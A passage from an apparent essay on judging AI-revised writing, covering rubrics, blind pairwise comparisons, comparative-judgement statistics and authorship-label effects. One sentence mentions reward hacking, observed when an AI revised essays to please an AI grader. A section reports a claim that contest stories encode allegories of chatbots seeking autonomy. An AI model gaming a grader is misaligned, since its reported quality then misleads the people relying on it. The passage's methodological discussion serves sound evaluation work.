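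Other evidence also points to small gains. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles* scored papers as posted online before peer review and as later published. The published versions were better by about one item out of 26. Abstracts of clinical trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* improved in an average of 0.9 areas between submission and publication, according to HealthDay (2025).

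How much a revision helps seems to depend on what the critic knows. Bruce and colleagues found that training reviewers didn't improve their reviews and that checklists didn't improve the final papers. They found that adding a statistician did improve the papers, but both trials of this took place at the journal *Medicina Clínica*. Journal reviewers have no part in writing the papers they review, and few papers go through more than a handful of rounds, so these findings give little reason to expect the same gains when an AI system criticizes its own memo ten times.

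### Expert scores for AI writing

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early rubric for AI stories. It adapted a standard psychological test of creativity into 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending feels earned. Ten experts in creative writing applied the questions to 48 stories. Stories by professional authors passed three to ten times as many of these tests as stories by the AI models of the time. The experts agreed only moderately on single questions, and more closely on how many a story passed. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do. Yes-or-no questions are also poorly suited to judging revisions, because an ending that improves from terrible to mediocre fails both times.

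Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tried to learn what good writing is from experts' edits. They used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that experts had edited, each scored from 1 to 10 before and after editing. From these they trained a reward model, which scores texts so that another system can choose or improve its output. They assumed in training that the edited version was better. This is a reasonable assumption about skilled editors, but the model still needed an independent test because the assumption could be wrong.

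One benchmark contains 4,729 judgements about which of two texts was better written. The best reward model chose the preferred text 74.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. General-purpose models available in early 2025 scored between 41 and 64 percent. The reward model's score is an average over five very different collections. It was almost perfect when one text was by a person and the other by an AI system, but fell to 67 percent when both were by skilled human writers, and to 51 percent on votes from the general public. A commercial AI detector with no training in judging quality scored 65 percent overall, by picking the human text in the mixed pairs and doing little better than chance on the rest. So part of the reward model's 74.3 percent probably comes from recognizing AI prose, which doesn't help in choosing between draft 9 and draft 10 when the same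 system wrote both. The 73 percent it scored on unseen pairs from the collection of edited paragraphs is more relevant to that choice.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the model in a revision procedure. They had AI systems write 100 drafts and generate 20 edited versions of each, then discarded versions that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a random surviving edit and the highest-scoring edit, with three writers judging each set. On average, the first draft ranked 2.26, the random edit 2.09 and the highest-scoring edit 1.58, where 1 is best. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the highest-scoring edit.

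Scores predicted writers' preferences much better when the gap between two texts was large. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55 percent of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80 percent of the time when they differed by more than three points. In a separate analysis, the researchers applied experts' edits to a paragraph one at a time, and each edit raised the median score by 0.2 points. For a difference that small, the score is little better than a coin toss. If the manager's draft 9 scores 6.1 and draft 10 scores 6.4, she has learned almost nothing, though a rise from 4 to 7.5 over the whole chain would be worth taking seriously. Picking the best of 20 versions is also fairly mild optimization, so the result doesn't show that the scores would remain trustworthy after a system had optimized for them over fifty rounds.

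One later result deserves less weight. The researchers retrained the model on paragraphs by five award-winning authors and published work by creative-writing students. They assigned a score of 10 to every paragraph by the award-winning authors and 7.5 to the students' work. The new model gave passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, and passages that AI systems wrote from brief prompts medians of 4.8 to 6.6. This ranking may well be right, but the researchers had built part of it into the training data by assigning scores based on the authors' reputations.

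Marking individual passages helps a writer more than giving a score does. Three of Shaib's copy-editors each marked up 71 news articles and 41 short answers, labelling every faulty passage with one or more types of fault. In one article, all three marked a quotation falsely attributed to a real climate scientist. The more passages the editors marked, the more likely they were to call the text slop, with a correlation of 0.70 for news and 0.51 for the answers. Even after three rounds of discussion, they agreed only loosely on the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with credit for partly matching sets of labels, was 0.45 for accuracy and bias, and 0.34 for both usefulness and style.

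### What the Unslop judges missed

A panel can also read every text closely and miss a pattern across them. In 2026, a group called Hyperstition AI held the Unslop contest, which invited people to produce good short stories with AI. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern and others wrote up the results in "Unslop Contest: Results and AI Allegory Steganography", as the essay is listed in the *'Unslop AI fiction contest' directory*. A reader quoted parts of it in the Hacker News thread *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, started by networked. Gwern reports that a large fraction of the stories can be read as allegories about chatbots, typically about how powerless they are and why they deserve more autonomy. Most judges did not notice this while reading the semifinalists.

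One of Gwern's examples is "The Tallyman", a horror story about a creature that collects debts. It behaves like a clerk and must follow its rules exactly, even when it seems to regret them. Gwern interprets the creature as a chatbot whose rules prevent it from acting on its conscience. In the thread, one reader who had just finished the story couldn't find that allegory, and said Senator McCarthy would have found Communist allegories in half of these stories. Another thought the creature obviously stood for AI, but couldn't find the moral.

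It isn't clear who is right. The judges' failure to notice the pattern doesn't settle it, because they were reading the stories one by one for quality, and you can't tell from one story that its theme recurs in a dozen others. Gwern found some of the allegories by going back with the idea already in mind, which is also how people find patterns that aren't there. A blind test could help, in which readers who know nothing about the contest get a mix of AI stories and human stories of the same genres and say what each is really about. If they answered "a chatbot" much more often for the AI stories, the pattern would be hard to dismiss.

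Judges who score texts one at a time can miss problems caused by repetition. Suppose an AI system revises every memo in a company and adds the same soothing sentence about how much management values its staff. A judge who scores one memo might find the sentence pleasant, but someone who reads thirty will stop believing it. A panel that evaluates a system rather than a single draft should therefore include a few people who each read many of its outputs together after the blind scoring is finished.

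Contests also rank entries against one another, so a winner may not be very good. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* described a first impression of the results as "not slop, but it's also not especially good", and added that the same is true of much human fiction. On the forum The Motte, one reader complained about purple prose and asked why a single bland taste needed three metaphors. Panels that only rank the drafts in a revision chain have the same problem, since one draft will come first even if all eleven are unfit to send.

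Readers also can't learn much from a finished text about how it was written. The judges of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize and their first readers cut 7,806 entries to five regional winners, as The Free Press (2026) reports. Critics then claimed that one of the winning stories was AI-written. To investigate, the foundation behind the prize had to look beyond the stories to drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and it accepted that the writers had not used AI. The disputed story went on to win the overall prize, according to Slashdot's *Short Story Accused of Being AI-written Goes on to Win*.

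### Do rubrics reward what is easy to name?

The most serious complaint about rubrics is that they favour qualities that are easy to describe in a list. An item about whether a memo states its deadline is much easier to write than one about whether it sounds like someone the directors trust. A revision can therefore gain points for its headings while losing a quality that no item covers.

Goodman's scale, as Cobo and colleagues extended it, shows how much the choice of items matters. Of its 36 items, 15 concern the reporting of results, while style, concision and organization have one item each. A paper whose style went from the worst possible to the best would gain four points, less than the 5.5 that came from adding a statistical reviewer. Among the item effects that Cobo and colleagues single out, the four largest were for quantitative methods, clear reporting, study design and the reporting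 of multiple measures. This emphasis suits medical research but would be wrong for a memo, even if the judges applied every item correctly.

Trying to make a rubric more reliable can make it miss more of what matters to judges. In Shaib's combined data, irrelevant material was the strongest predictor that an editor would call a text slop, followed closely by tone. Yet the editors agreed poorly about which texts had these faults. The chance-corrected agreement measure AC1 was only 0.22 for relevance and 0.20 for tone, far below the figure for factual errors. Keeping only the items on which judges agree would raise the rubric's measured reliability but drop two of the faults that mattered most to the verdict.

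*Does peer review improve the statistical content of manuscripts?* (Garcia-Costa, Forte and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach further by counting the different statistical terms in each of 27,467 submissions to four journals. During peer review, about half of the accepted papers gained terms and a quarter lost some. The count is perfectly repeatable, but the researchers warn that a change in it doesn't necessarily mean a better paper.

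Defenders of rubrics reply that judgements without one are hard to question. If three experts give draft 10 a 6 and draft 0 a 7, the manager can't tell whether they overlooked the deadline, disliked the tone or were tired. Separate scores for each criterion show her which ones lowered the total. They also let people argue about priorities afterwards, since a reader who thinks Cobo's total gives too much weight to statistics can reweight the item scores.

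This is a good reply if the scores for particular items explain the judges' opinions, but judges may form their opinions first and choose the scores to fit. Shaib's editors decided whether a text was slop before they marked its faults, so some of the marks could be justifications for a verdict they had already reached. Reversing the order isn't an obvious improvement, because judges who have just worked through a list will tend to base their overall verdict on it. A panel could ask half of its judges for the overall score first and the other half for the item scores first. If the results differ, the rubric is influencing the verdict as well as explaining it.

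On balance, a rubric is worth having, as long as nobody relies on its total alone. If draft 10 beats draft 0 on every item but gets a lower overall score, the manager should ask the judges what the rubric left out. If they say the memo no longer sounds like her, she can add an item for that before the next panel. But she should be careful about showing the new item to the AI system that revises her memos, because that could encourage reward hacking, which Pan and colleagues observed when an AI system revised essays for an AI grader.

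## Blind side-by-side comparisons

Readers see the two drafts side by side, labelled only X and Y, and choose the one that would work better for its intended audience. Seeing both drafts lets them notice what one has lost, such as the word "roughly" in a manager's cost estimate. Because they don't give scores, a reader who usually marks harshly doesn't skew the result.

### Do people compare better than they score?

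The American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave this method a mathematical basis in 1927. His law of comparative judgement turns choices between pairs into a scale, even for qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the quality of handwriting or the seriousness of crimes. He assumed that a person's impression of the same thing varies slightly each time they look at it. The better of two handwriting samples therefore makes the stronger impression only slightly more than half the time if the two are nearly equal, but almost always if they differ greatly. How often one sample is chosen over the other thus indicates how far apart they are in quality.

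Schools in England now use the idea, called comparative judgement, to assess essays. The main provider there, No More Marking, has worked with more than 2,000 schools in England and Wales since 2017 and assessed over 3 million pieces of writing. The company argues in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that people are bad at absolute judgements of any kind. In its online game, most players get fewer than half their answers right when they judge eight shades of purple one at a time, but get them all right when they compare shades in pairs. One reader objected that teachers have spent years reading, while nobody has spent years matching numbers to shades of purple.

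Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, find the psychological case for the method weaker than its advocates suggest. Thurstone worked with items that people could take in almost at a glance. A judge comparing two essays has to remember one while reading the other, and may fall back on a private standard of what a good essay looks like, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. Advocates often quote the psychologist Donald Laming's claim that all judgements are comparisons, but seldom add his next point, that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal".

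Tes, an education magazine, reported a study of writing by 349 Year 6 pupils, aged 10 or 11. A teacher using the official rubric gave the same grade as a senior moderator 70 percent of the time, and with comparative judgement the figure was 88 percent. Some of the improvement would have come from pooling alone, because a grade from comparative judgement combines many people's choices, while each rubric grade came from one teacher.

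In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) separated the effect of seeing essays side by side from the effect of combining many judgements. They used 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. One group of examiners had compared the essays in random pairs, and 17 others had each marked all 150 in the ordinary way. For every real comparison, the researchers took the marks one of the 17 had given the same two essays and counted the higher mark as a win. Scores from these simulated comparisons predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments about as well as scores from the real ones. Seeing two essays side by side apparently had not improved the examiners' judgement. The benefit came from having many judgements per essay and a statistical model that removes differences in harshness.

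Comparing is quick, at about 3.5 minutes per pair against roughly 7 minutes to mark one essay. But each essay needs many comparisons. The whole exercise took about as long as having three examiners mark every essay, and it predicted other results only about as well as having two. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 examiners. They estimate that comparing 1,000 essays ten times each would take 304 hours and give a reliability of 0.75. Three examiners per essay, using a simplified rubric, would take 157 hours and give 0.84. (The two reliabilities come from different essays and different formulas, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.)

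These results are a good reason not to assume that comparison is always the better way to rank a pile of essays. They are weaker evidence about revisions, because a reader can see exactly what draft 10 left out by looking at draft 0, but learns little about one pupil's essay from another pupil's essay on the same topic. Repeating Benton and Gallacher's simulation with pairs of drafts could test this.

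### How pairing can inflate reliability

Steedle and Ferrara reviewed 16 exercises in comparative judgement and found reliabilities from 0.73 to 0.99, as Kelly and colleagues report. The usual statistic is scale separation reliability:

reliability = (*V* − *E*) ÷ *V*

Here *V* is the variance of the texts' estimated scores and *E* is their average squared standard error. If *V* is 4 and *E* is 1, reliability is 0.75. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) collected the original choices from 101 datasets in several disciplines. They conclude that ten comparisons per text are generally enough, and that researchers should aim for a reliability of 0.8 on this statistic rather than the customary 0.7.

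The highest reliability figures often come from adaptive comparative judgement, in which software uses the results so far to pair texts that seem close in quality. This avoids comparisons between very good and very bad essays, which reveal little. But *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that the method can produce reliabilities above 0.8 from random data.

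For example, suppose a coin toss decides every comparison among four texts. In round one, A beats B and C beats D. The software then pairs the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other. However the coin lands, one text finishes with two wins, one with two losses, and two with one of each. This always looks like a sensible ranking, and no result contradicts it, because a round-one loser never gets the chance to beat a round-one winner in round two. Random pairing would sometimes have matched a winner against a loser. The loser would have won half the time, and those upsets would have revealed that the results were random.

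The essays Benton and Gallacher used had also been judged in an adaptive exercise, with a reported reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairs. When judges compared a subset of the essays in every possible pairing, the adaptive exercise's estimated reliability fell to 0.84. Even 0.84 may be too high, because the adaptive scores predicted the pupils' other results slightly less well than the random-pair scores did. Kinnear and colleagues report that many researchers now avoid adaptive pairing, and *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* acknowledges the problem. Random pairing doesn't fully solve it, as *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* notes that the reliability statistic may also be too high when judges hold different standards.

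### When stepwise wins don't add up

A chain of revisions can lead to much the same error. If the manager compares each draft only with the one before and never compares draft 10 with draft 0, a series of wins will look like steady progress, even though draft 10 may be no better than draft 0.

The Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to turn choices into scores, makes it possible to check. It gives each text a positive strength. If *a* is the strength of text A and *b* is the strength of text B, then

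probability that A beats B = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Suppose draft 1 beats draft 0 in 60 percent of comparisons. The odds are 60 to 40, so draft 1 is 1.5 times as strong as draft 0. If draft 2 also beats draft 1 in 60 percent of comparisons, it is 1.5 times as strong as draft 1 and 2.25 times as strong as draft 0. Draft 2 should therefore beat draft 0 in 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 69 percent, of comparisons. Thurstone's version, which uses bell curves, also gives 69 percent, so the prediction hardly depends on the choice of model. After ten such steps, draft 10 should beat draft 0 about 98 percent of the time.

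Now suppose that readers compare draft 2 with draft 0 directly, and draft 2 wins only 45 percent. No single scale of quality can produce all three results. Fitting one anyway, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, gives this:

| Comparison | Observed wins for the newer draft | Best-fitting single scale |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 against draft 0 | 60% | 52% |
| Draft 2 against draft 1 | 60% | 52% |
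| Draft 2 against draft 0 | 45% | 53% |

The fitted scale still ranks draft 2 first and draft 0 last, although readers who compared those two directly slightly preferred draft 0. Someone who published only the ranking would report an improvement that didn't appear in the direct comparison, so any report should include the raw win rates for each pair.

Such a pattern can arise when readers weigh different qualities in different pairs, as in the circle of three drafts that each beat another on two counts out of three. It can also arise when each revision adds a pleasant sentence and the added length becomes noticeable only after several revisions. For example, readers may find a 560-word memo a little warmer than the 500-word original, and a 630-word version a little warmer still, but a reader who compares the longest version directly with the original may wonder what the extra 130 words are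 for.

So the latest draft has to be compared with the original as well as with its predecessor. If the manager can run only one comparison, it should be draft 10 against draft 0. She doesn't need most of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven drafts. If draft 10 loses, she can ask new readers who haven't seen either draft to compare draft 5 with draft 0, which will give her some idea of when the drafts got worse. A revision loop that keeps the blind winner of each round needs the same check, because each round compares the new draft only with the previous winner.

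### How many comparisons

A preference of 60 to 40 is hard to see in a small sample. The usual planning standard is 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means an 80 percent chance of detecting the preference if it exists, and a 5 percent chance of announcing one when readers are really split evenly. If *p* is the true share who prefer the newer draft, the number of independent comparisons needed is approximately

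*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) ÷ (*p* − 0.5)]²

This comes to 194 comparisons for *p* = 0.6 and 783 for *p* = 0.55, so halving the distance from an even split roughly quadruples the number needed.

Judgements of the same text are usually not independent. Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI system improves its memos in general, and asks five people to compare the original and revision of each memo. If one revision is bad, all five are likely to reject it, so their verdicts partly repeat one another. With *m* judges per memo and a correlation of *r* between verdicts on the same memo, the company needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many judgements as it would if they were all independent. With five judges and a correlation of 0.3, that is 2.2 times as many.

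| True preference | Independent comparisons | Judgements, at five per memo | Memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 47 | 104 | 21 |
| 60:40 | 194 | 427 | 86 |
| 55:45 | 783 | 1,723 | 345 |

Adding judges to the same memos soon adds little. If judges' verdicts on the same memo have a correlation of 0.3, a thousand judges on one memo provide only about as much information for this purpose as three independent comparisons, so the company should spend its money on more memos. It should also spread the work over many judges, because each person's taste affects all of that person's verdicts.

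For the manager's single memo, the sample consists of readers. If she wants to know what managers at other firms would prefer, she needs about 194 of them to detect a 60:40 preference. With only twelve, at least ten would have to choose the same draft before she could rule out an even split, and if the true preference were 60:40, that would happen only about one time in twelve. If she cares only about her own twelve directors, she can ask them all and count their choices.

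These numbers differ from the ten comparisons per text that Kinnear and colleagues recommend because their rule is for placing a whole set of texts on a scale, and those texts often differ a lot. Two drafts of one memo may be so similar that ten comparisons barely show the difference.

With 194 comparisons, the 45 percent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 52 percent. That range is far below 69 percent, even after allowing for errors in the two stepwise results, so the stepwise wins clearly didn't accumulate. But the range includes 50 percent, so this evidence doesn't show that draft 2 is worse than draft 0.

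### Keeping the comparison fair

Half the readers should see the newer draft first and half should see it second. Suppose the two drafts are equally good, but people favour whichever they read second by 60 to 40, perhaps because they already understand the situation from reading the first. If the newer draft always comes second, it will win 60 percent of comparisons. With the order balanced, it will win 50 percent. Showing the same person both orders doesn't work well, since people remember what they chose.

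Length is harder to deal with. If draft 0 has 500 words and draft 10 has 800, judges might prefer draft 10 for its detail or apparent effort. Benton and Gallacher checked whether comparing essays, rather than marking them, increases the influence of length, and found no sign that it does. Under both methods, very short essays did badly and very long ones did no better than average. Those judges were experienced examiners, though, and a casual reader may well be easier to impress. It is better to ask the reviser for a second version within, say, 5 percent of the original length, and to test both versions against the original, than to trim the longer draft by hand, which would create a draft that nobody intends to send. If only the 800-word version beats the original, the revision's advantage depends on the extra words, and the manager can ask whether her directors will read them.

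Readers also need a way to answer "no difference". Walland and Benton allowed no ties, which makes sense when an exam board has to rank candidates. But suppose that out of 100 readers, 25 prefer draft 10, 15 prefer draft 0 and 60 can't tell them apart. If the 60 had to choose, they might split evenly, and the result would be 55 to 45. If their answers were dropped instead, draft 10 would win with 25 out of 40, or 62.5 percent. The results should include all three counts. Lazy readers can answer "no difference" to avoid comparing the drafts, but including a few pairs with an obvious difference will reveal who is doing this.

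Nobody who helped with the revision should judge it. A manager would recognize her own opening sentence however the drafts were labeled, and a colleague who suggested moving the deadline to the top would look for it there. An AI system that wrote the revision is also a poor judge.

*Sleep supports the consolidation of newly learned statistical concepts* is a good model for a blind comparison, although it tested memory instead of revision. Participants wrote explanations of what a *p*-value is in more than one session. The researchers mixed the answers from all groups and sessions and shuffled them into pairs. Ten markers, all with doctorates in psychology and experience teaching the topic, chose the better answer in each pair without knowing who had written it or when. Each marker had a different set of 118 pairs, and every answer appeared 20 times across all the sets.

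It also helps to record how long each choice takes. Benton and Gallacher found that their judges took about as long as a good reader needs to read both essays. They point out that 23 seconds per pair, a figure No More Marking had published for exam essays, would mean reading essays as long as theirs at almost 3,000 words a minute. It is reasonable to discard choices made too quickly for the judge to have read both texts, but much riskier to discard judges because they disagree with the others. If one of the manager's readers disagrees with the rest, that reader might be the only one who noticed the missing "roughly". Walland and Benton removed a judge whose choices fitted the model badly, which is common practice, but Kelly and colleagues note that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that comparative judgement captures the collective view of experts.

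### Pupils' drafts and redrafts

The largest recent use of comparative judgement on revised writing is No More Marking's redraft project. In March 2026, Year 6 pupils wrote a story in response to a picture. They then received feedback from a mixture of people and AI, and rewrote the story. *Is AI feedback true but useless?* gives the main results for nearly 9,000 pupils at 211 schools. The average score rose by 8 points, an effect size of about 0.2 (the gain divided by the standard deviation of scores). But only 64 percent of pupils scored higher the second time, and "the rest went backwards".

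With so many pupils, the average gain is too large to be due to chance. The claim that over a third of pupils' writing got worse is much weaker. An effect size of 0.2 for an 8-point gain means scores have a standard deviation of about 40 points. Suppose each score has a reliability of 0.85, which is respectable for this kind of assessment. Two pieces of equal quality would then often get different scores, and the standard deviation of those chance differences would be about 22 points. Even if every pupil had truly improved by exactly 8 points, about 36 percent would still have scored lower on the redraft. Some redrafts almost certainly did get worse, but we can't tell how many from the published figures.

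A pilot at a school in Leeds the year before had a similar pattern. *Dynamic writing assessment with AI* reports that 79 pupils gained 12 points on average, but only 61 percent of them improved. The company attributed this partly to time pressure. However, people judged all the originals and AI judged all the redrafts, so if AI rated writing slightly differently from the teachers, the difference would show up as progress or decline. In its guidance for the 2026 project, the company recommended that AI make 90 percent of the judgements, but suggested that schools might want to have AI do all the judging of redrafts.

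Changes in individual scores are hard to explain. No More Marking describes one pupil in the pilot who gained 69 points after fixing a run-on sentence and turning a mysterious figure into the main character's mother. Another lost 21 points after correcting a capital letter and naming his characters. Those changes sound like small improvements, and the drop is well within the chance variation calculated above, so his story may not have got worse.

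A teacher who took part in 2026 explained the falls differently in a comment on the results. The teacher wrote that stronger writers tended to start a new story after the feedback, while weaker ones adapted the story they had, and that the stronger writers also seemed to pay more attention to the feedback than to their own voice. This fits the pilot, in which the weakest group gained 15 points and the strongest gained 9. But extreme scores tend to move back towards the average on a second test, which would produce the same difference without any change in how pupils write.

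Readers can also disagree about what counted as better. In one of the most improved pieces from the 2025 project, quoted in *How do students redraft their writing?*, a girl originally "woke up to a loud bang". In the redraft she was "jolted awake by a thunderous bang" and stumbled to the window with her heart pounding. No More Marking praises the vocabulary and the corrected sentences. The original did run several sentences together, but whether "thunderous" helps is a matter of taste, and a reader of another post in the series complained that primary schools push children to over-write.

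No More Marking openly says that the project isn't a randomized trial. No group redrafted without feedback, so nobody can tell how much of the 8 points came from the feedback and how much from a second attempt. The company accepted this when a reader raised it.

The descriptions of the project also include no direct comparison of a pupil's redraft with that pupil's own first draft. Both go onto one scale through comparisons with other pieces. Adding direct pairs would be valuable and take little extra work. With 9,000 pupils and one uninvolved human judge per pair, they could detect an average preference as small as 51.5% to 48.5%. They would show whether people who see both versions agree with the scores, but one verdict per pupil is far too few to identify which pupils had improved.

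### What a preference leaves out

A win rate measures how consistently readers prefer one text, not how much better it is. If a revision only corrects "Firday" to "Friday", almost every careful reader will prefer it, so the two drafts will be far apart on a Bradley-Terry scale even though the improvement is trivial. A revision that restores a missing "roughly" to a cost estimate may matter much more but win by a much smaller margin if half the readers don't notice the change. A follow-up question such as "Would it matter to you which of these went out?" gives some idea of the size of the improvement.

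A reader's choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. Walland and Benton told their examiners that they could go by instinct and needn't justify their decisions. That keeps judging fast, but two groups can then produce equally reliable scales for different reasons. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which students and teachers compared pupils' accounts of a chemistry experiment. The students favoured factual recall and the teachers favoured scientific explanation, but this difference couldn't be seen from the reliabilities, which were 0.89 and 0.87. Readers can write a sentence explaining their choice after making it, though some will invent a reason.

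A draft can also win every comparison and still be unfit to send. To address this, No More Marking adds anchor scripts, pieces from earlier assessments with known scores, so that even a small exercise can be scored on the national scale. The manager could similarly mix in two old memos about comparable decisions, one that got a prompt answer from the directors and one that led to a week of confused emails. If draft 10 beats draft 0 but loses to both old memos, it has improved but still isn't fit to send.

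## When experts and ordinary readers disagree

A blind comparison shows which draft its judges prefer, but different judges might prefer the other one. In Diederich's study of essay grading, a reader's profession affected grades less than one might expect. But in studies of AI writing, people trained in creative writing have sometimes reached the opposite verdict from the general public.

### Easy poems and difficult ones

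In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) used the first five short poems that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in the style of each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. In one experiment, 1,634 people tried to tell the poets' real poems from the imitations and were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In another, 696 people rated ten of the poems and scored the imitations about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale.

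Most participants rarely read poetry, and they seem to have found the imitations easier to understand. When explaining their guesses, they complained 144 times that a real poem didn't make sense and 29 times that an imitation didn't. Porter and Machery think readers expected to prefer human poems, so they took enjoying a poem as a sign that a person had written it.

Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, replied that the imitations are easy to recognize. A reader who attributed to ChatGPT every Shakespearean sonnet, every poem that is a single couplet, and every poem in four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB would be right about 88 percent of the time, for both the imitations and the real poems. Davis considers Whitman's own poem far better than the imitation of Whitman, but allows that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable. He also cites a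 1929 book by the critic I. A. Richards, whose students criticized poems without knowing who had written them. Some praised bombast by Alfred Noyes, while a sonnet by John Donne was poorly received. Readers in blind tests can therefore prefer easy work to difficult work even when people wrote both.

Porter and Machery's study is now mainly of historical interest because it used ChatGPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, and had no panel of poetry experts to compare with its participants.

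### Trained writers and the general public

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgments of expert writers and ordinary readers. The study recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. These writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. All worked from the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts and a description of what the passage should contain. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without being told who had written them. No writer judged their own work.

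The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage, with the published odds ratios in brackets.

| | Better written, prompting only | Closer to the author's style, prompting only | Better written, after fine-tuning | Closer to the author's style, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
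| Trained writers | 27% (0.13) | 29% (0.16) | 58% (1.87) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers | 57% (1.82) | 51% (1.06) | 70% (5.42) | 80% (16.65) |

The odds ratios sound more dramatic than the preferences. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human passage. If *p* is the share of choices that go to AI, the first odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) and the second are the same fraction upside down, so

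odds ratio = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]²

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that the trained writers still chose the AI passage about 27 percent of the time.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a higher figure for what appear to be the same expert judgements. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of pairs before fine-tuning, compared with 44 percent for 131 lay judges. Both percentages are based on majority verdicts, from three experts or five lay judges per pair. If three independent judges each choose the human passage 73 percent of the time, the majority will choose it about 82 percent of the time, so the higher figure doesn't indicate a stronger preference.

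The general readers' preference for AI writing is also only an average, and individual readers disagreed widely. Before fine-tuning, agreement on writing quality (measured by kappa) was 0.41 among the trained writers but only 0.08 among general readers, so one general reader's preference was almost useless for predicting another's.

Lay judges often explained their choices by saying that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow, while experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' motives and particular images. In one pair, an expert praised a passage for its idiosyncratic narrator, but a lay judge marked it down partly because they had to read it twice. Another lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences.

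Support for AI on writing quality rose after fine-tuning for 24 of the 30 authors who remained, so dropping the other 20 doesn't explain the reversal. But imitating a famous author for a page is an unusual task, and a model trained on everything the author wrote has an obvious advantage at it, whereas an office memo has no comparable body of work to train on.

Tests with newer models have had mixed results. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), 15 avid readers compared published human translations of 15 recent novels with translations by a system that used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to translate, review and revise. After reading about 8,000 words of both versions, they preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. They then compared the same text in passages of about 300 words and chose the human version 522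 times out of 772. The share of passages in which they preferred the AI version ranged from 4 to 88 percent, depending on the book.

*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) reports a much smaller test. Its five readers preferred drama scripts written by people to scripts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 47 of 75 comparisons, and preferred the AI scripts in 21. One reader preferred the AI script in nine of her 15 pairs. Two of the five readers also co-wrote the paper, so this is weak evidence.

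The study closest to ordinary revision is *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026). Raters compared scientific texts with versions that an AI model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the revisions, especially for clarity and excitement. On trustworthiness and authenticity, some strongly preferred the originals and others the revisions. None of these three studies compared a separate group of experts with the general public on the same texts, so they can't show whether the 2025 gap persists with newer models.

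### What a label does

Readers may also judge a text differently when they are told who wrote it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them, and 556 people chose the version that better matched each style. Without labels, they chose the AI version 55.3 percent of the time. Correct labels reduced this to 47.8 percent, and swapped labels raised it to 61.5 percent. Swapping the labels therefore shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 34.3 points for 13 AI judges.

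Porter and Machery found a similar effect with poems. People who believed AI had written all ten poems rated their overall quality about 0.8 points lower than people who believed human poets had written them. But the human label credited a professional poet, so part of the difference may be due to the prestige of poets.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, used a less impressive name. They showed 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude, and credited it to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to nobody. The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 with Taylor's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none, and these differences could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.20 gap between the human and AI labels is roughly −0.2 to 0.6. A modest penalty for the AI label is possible, but one as large as in the poetry experiment looks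 unlikely here.

The label did change how much work readers thought went into the story. They typically estimated that it took 148 minutes to write when it was credited to J. Taylor and six minutes when it was credited to Claude. People who disliked AI were also less willing to recommend the story if it carried Claude's name, while the label made little difference to people who liked AI.

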